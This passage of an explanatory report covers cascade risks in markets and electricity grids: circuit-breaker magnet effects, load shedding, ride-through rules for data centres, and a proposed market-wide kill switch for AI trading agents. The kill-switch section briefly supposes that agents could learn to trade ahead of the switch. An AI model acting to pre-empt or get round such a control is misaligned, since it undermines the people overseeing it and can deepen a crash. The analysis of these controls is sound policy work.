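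Finding the effect in real prices is difficult because a price is more likely to hit a nearby limit than a distant one, even when no trader fears a halt. If a share typically moves 1% in an hour and is equally likely to rise or fall, it has about a 5% chance of touching a level 2% below its current price within the hour, and a 32% chance of touching a level 1% below. Researchers therefore have to show that prices speed up near the limit by more than such a calculation predicts.

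The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied shares in Taiwan, where a daily limit stops prices from moving any further that day. Prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak, which is hard to explain by panic selling. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction. A working group of US exchanges and other market participants also found no significant magnet effect in March 2020. The length of the halt may plausibly explain the difference, since traders have less to fear from a halt of a few minutes than from one that lasts the rest of the day.

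China's rule combined the worst features: it closed the market for the rest of the day, and did so only two percentage points beyond the first pause. The regulator blamed a magnet effect when it withdrew the rule. The speed of the second fall supports this. Prices fell by 2% in six minutes, while a typical six-minute move would be about 0.5% even with a daily volatility of 3%. But volatility is much higher than usual on a day of panic. Investors were also worried about the falling yuan and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the breaker was probably not the only cause.

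AI traders could strengthen the effect because the trigger levels are public and a program can recalculate the chance of a halt many times a second. Agents using the same model might also reach the 15% threshold at the same time. They could instead judge that a short halt will bring buyers back, and wait. No experiment discussed here included a circuit breaker in a market of AI agents, so whether they would strengthen the effect is still unknown.

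### Cutting off customers and splitting the grid

When frequency drops too far, relays automatically disconnect groups of customers. In continental Europe this load shedding begins at 49 cycles a second and continues in steps if the frequency keeps falling. In the example above, disconnecting customers whose demand equals 5% of capacity halves the shortfall and so halves the rate of fall, and a second step of the same size stops the fall. This keeps the frequency from dropping so low that generators disconnect to avoid damage, which would deepen the shortage.

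Relays set to the same frequency all act together, which is usually what the grid needs. This becomes dangerous when they respond to the wrong problem or disconnect the wrong customers. Spain's load shedding worked as designed but tended to raise a voltage that was already too high. A relay that measures only frequency cannot detect whether a district is supplying power to the grid. If a district uses 50 MW while its rooftop solar panels produce 60 MW, disconnecting it removes 10 MW of supply and makes the shortage worse.

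Splitting the grid, or islanding, stops a disturbance by cutting the lines it travels along. Each part then has to balance its own supply and demand. On 8 January 2021, a device in a Croatian substation disconnected under heavy load, and a cascade of line outages split the continental European grid in two within a minute. According to ENTSO-E's investigation, the north-western part lost about 5,800 MW of imports, and its frequency fell to 49.74 Hz. The south-eastern part had a matching surplus, and its frequency rose to 50.6 Hz. Large industrial customers in France and Italy, which are paid to accept interruptions, automatically disconnected about 1,700 MW of demand. Neither part collapsed, and operators reconnected them after about an hour.

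Islanding, or separating part of a grid from the rest, did not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Disconnecting the lines to France protected the rest of Europe but left the peninsula with too little working generation to keep running on its own. Islanding therefore helps most where planners have chosen the boundaries in advance and each side keeps enough flexible generation and demand. Markets have no close equivalent, because cutting the links between exchanges also cuts off buyers, as Menkveld's account of the 2010 flash crash explains.

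### Ride-through rules

Load shedding responds to an existing shortage, while a ride-through rule tries to prevent a shortage or surplus by requiring equipment to stay connected through brief changes in voltage or frequency. In Virginia, such a rule would have interrupted the common shock by keeping the data centres connected during the dips, so there would have been no sudden rise in voltage to disconnect other sites.

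When a data centre stays connected during a voltage dip, its power supplies keep drawing nearly the same power, so at 80% of normal voltage they take 25% more current, which lowers the voltage further. A good rule may therefore let a site reduce its demand during a deep dip, as long as it restores it soon afterwards. The return also needs planning, because thousands of megawatts of demand coming back in the same second would create a shortage.

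A badly chosen standard can make equipment act in unison. German rules once required small solar systems to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 cycles a second. By 2011, the systems with this setting could supply far more than 3,000 MW, the largest sudden loss that Europe's reserves are meant to cover. A slight surplus of power on a sunny day could have made them disconnect together, causing a severe shortage. Germany later had many owners change their settings so that systems reduced output gradually or disconnected at different frequencies. PJM had a related problem with wind and solar plants that disconnected during minor disturbances, and adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019.

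The rules for data centres are still being developed. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, not data centres. Grid companies should collect each site's protection settings, including those of its backup power supplies, and study which faults could make many sites disconnect together, which ordinary N-1 studies miss. They should review a site again if its settings change or it converts from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. They should also work with data centres to improve ride-through as far as the equipment allows.

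The alert calls for tests before a site enters service, if possible at voltages 10% above and below normal. These tests are useful, but they would not reproduce the repeated, much deeper voltage dips of the 2024 Virginia disturbance. An engineer would have to read the settings or simulate a series of faults to find the control that counts dips.

Recipients of the NERC alert had to answer 33 questions by 3 August, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains, but faced no penalty for ignoring the actions it listed. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says companies "must implement" these actions, which overstates their force, because the alert states that it creates no obligation to take them.

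Binding rules come from a separate process. On 16 July, six days before the largest Virginia disturbance, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). The order gave NERC until 31 December to submit its first standards for computational loads, the electricity demand of servers and other computing equipment. A work plan for later standards is due by 1 March 2027. NERC had already planned to finish by the end of the year, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered.

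NERC (2026) released three draft standards for comment in August. They cover studies and data for connecting a site, communication with operators, and protection coordination and disturbance recording. The drafts passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, ahead of the deadline, and PJM submitted separate ones (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's standards become enforceable only once FERC approves them.

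This first set does not include minimum limits for voltage or frequency ride-through. PJM expects those in 2027. Until then, the national rules will mostly help grid companies find out how data centres would behave, without requiring data centres to change that behaviour.

The proposed standards also leave out smaller sites. They apply only to loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC's May draft of the rules for deciding which sites must register set lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. A single 40 MW site can do little harm, but 30 of them with the same dip counter could take 1,200 MW of load off the grid at once, about as much as stayed off for hours in 2024.

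Texas, which runs a largely separate grid, has moved faster, and its ride-through requirements took effect on 1 August 2026. Cooper (2026) writes in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to the new standard were about to start operating in November. Cooper heads ON.energy, a company that sells power equipment, and presents these sites as proof that firm rules need not slow construction. The sites have not yet been through a disturbance, so they can't show whether the rules work in one.

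A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, also requires new loads of 75 MW or more to be able to disconnect when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. A data centre there must therefore stay connected through a brief dip but disconnect during a real shortage. Disconnecting during a dip would create an imbalance, whereas during a shortage it would correct one, so a controller that confused the two would do harm in either case.

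### A kill switch for AI traders

In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England asked whether markets need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash (Breeden, 2026). She posed this as a question for the Bank's simulation work on AI agents and did not propose a specific rule. By September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

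European Union rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately. This can stop one faulty program, like Knight's, but a switch for the whole market would require several harder decisions.

First, a halt on AI agents needs a trigger. A fall in prices is easy to measure, but it may be a correct response to bad news, in which case stopping the agents would only delay the fall. A trigger based on the agents' behaviour would need to identify their orders. European rules already require firms to record which algorithm was responsible for a trade, but these records do not show whether two firms' algorithms use the same language model. The trigger must also work when data are incomplete, as they were in August 2015, when the index was stale.

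Deciding which AI agents to switch off is just as difficult, because they may be buying as well as selling. Suppose the agents want to sell 500 shares a minute and buy 300, while other traders want to sell 500 and buy 500. Switching off the agents removes the excess of 200 sales. But if the agents want to sell 300 and buy 500, while the others want to sell 700 and buy 500, switching off the agents turns a balanced market into one with 200 more shares for sale each minute than anyone wants to buy. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). If the agents were the main market makers, switching them all off would remove the liquidity they supply.

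Someone must also have the authority to act. An exchange can stop trading quickly but sees only its own market. A regulator sees more but may need minutes to decide. The company that provides a model could cut off all its users, but that would include firms whose agents are behaving well and customers outside finance. Agents stopped in London could keep selling related contracts in New York unless the authorities had agreed on a joint procedure. An automatic switch would avoid the wait for a decision but could act on a false alarm.

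Stopping an agent does not close its existing positions. An agent might buy $10 million of shares and then sell futures to hedge them. If a kill switch stops it between the two trades, a 3% fall in the shares costs its owner $300,000. Ordering agents to close all positions would be worse, because they would all have to trade at once, which could start a fire sale. Cancelling open orders while letting people reduce risk by hand is safer, but only if the firm still has people who understand what the agent was doing.

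A kill switch would interrupt a common shock from a faulty model and any cascade in which the agents respond to one another. It would not stop lenders from demanding money or people from selling. If agents learned to trade before the switch acted, it could also create its own magnet effect, and orders could surge when everyone switched their agents back on. Stopping only the agents that share a faulty model, and restarting them in groups, would reduce both dangers but requires knowing which model each agent uses.

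### Changing the system beforehand

Other measures change in advance how agents or devices will respond to a shock. Varying their settings weakens a common shock because fewer participants act on the same signal. If equal numbers of the Virginia data centres had been set to switch to backup power after three, four, five and six dips within a minute, only half of the 1,260 MW that left the grid at the third dip would have done so, because no minute in 2024 contained more than four dips. In Kohli's simulated market, varying the risk rules was the most effective single change.

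But variety also means that some participants respond earlier than average, and in Watts's model such easily moved agents can start a cascade that identical agents would have resisted. A test of common shocks would miss this risk. If a few data centres disconnect early, for example, they could raise the voltage enough to disconnect others. Variation above a minimum standard is safer than variation alone, because even the most sensitive site then tolerates an ordinary voltage dip.

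Slower execution weakens price feedback by giving new bids time to arrive between sales. It suits planned sales better than urgent ones, since a fund that must repay a loan tomorrow cannot sell over five days. It can also lead traders on the same schedule to send their orders at the same time each day, and others may notice the pattern and sell first. Random timing would help with both problems. In a grid, slower switching can help when equipment would overreact to a passing dip, but delay is dangerous when frequency is falling.

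Reducing shared dependencies limits how many agents one fault can reach. In Kohli's simulation, it helped when one provider failed but not during ordinary market-wide selling. Backup arrangements may create a new dependency. For example, three providers might serve 40%, 40% and 20% of firms. If the first fails and its customers move to the other two in proportion to their size, the second suddenly has to serve 67% of firms. If it has capacity for only 60%, it fails too, as the overloaded power lines did. Breeden raised the possibility of requiring key firms to have completely separate backup systems in case of cyberattacks. These would also prevent this kind of overload, provided that the firms did not all choose the same backup.

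She also suggested that researchers test whether an agent's objectives could include public policy goals, such as not adding to a crash. Such goals would influence the decision to sell, which no halt can change. But if selling early is profitable, a firm whose agent holds back loses money to firms whose agents don't. A rule requiring these goals would therefore have to apply to enough of the market to change what each firm expects the others to do.

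Changes made in advance help in a fast cascade because nobody has to recognise it in time. Nagaraj and Lee argue that they are also the only measures that help with irreversible actions. But engineers can prepare only for responses they have foreseen, and a kill switch or a halt might still stop an agent that fails in an unexpected way. That control has to work when it is needed, though, and emergency controls go unused for years. Knight's stop counter had gone untested for seven years when it was needed. A firm can test its own switch by cutting off its agents on a quiet day and checking which orders and positions remain. Testing a market-wide switch would mean stopping many firms at once, so simulation has to come first.
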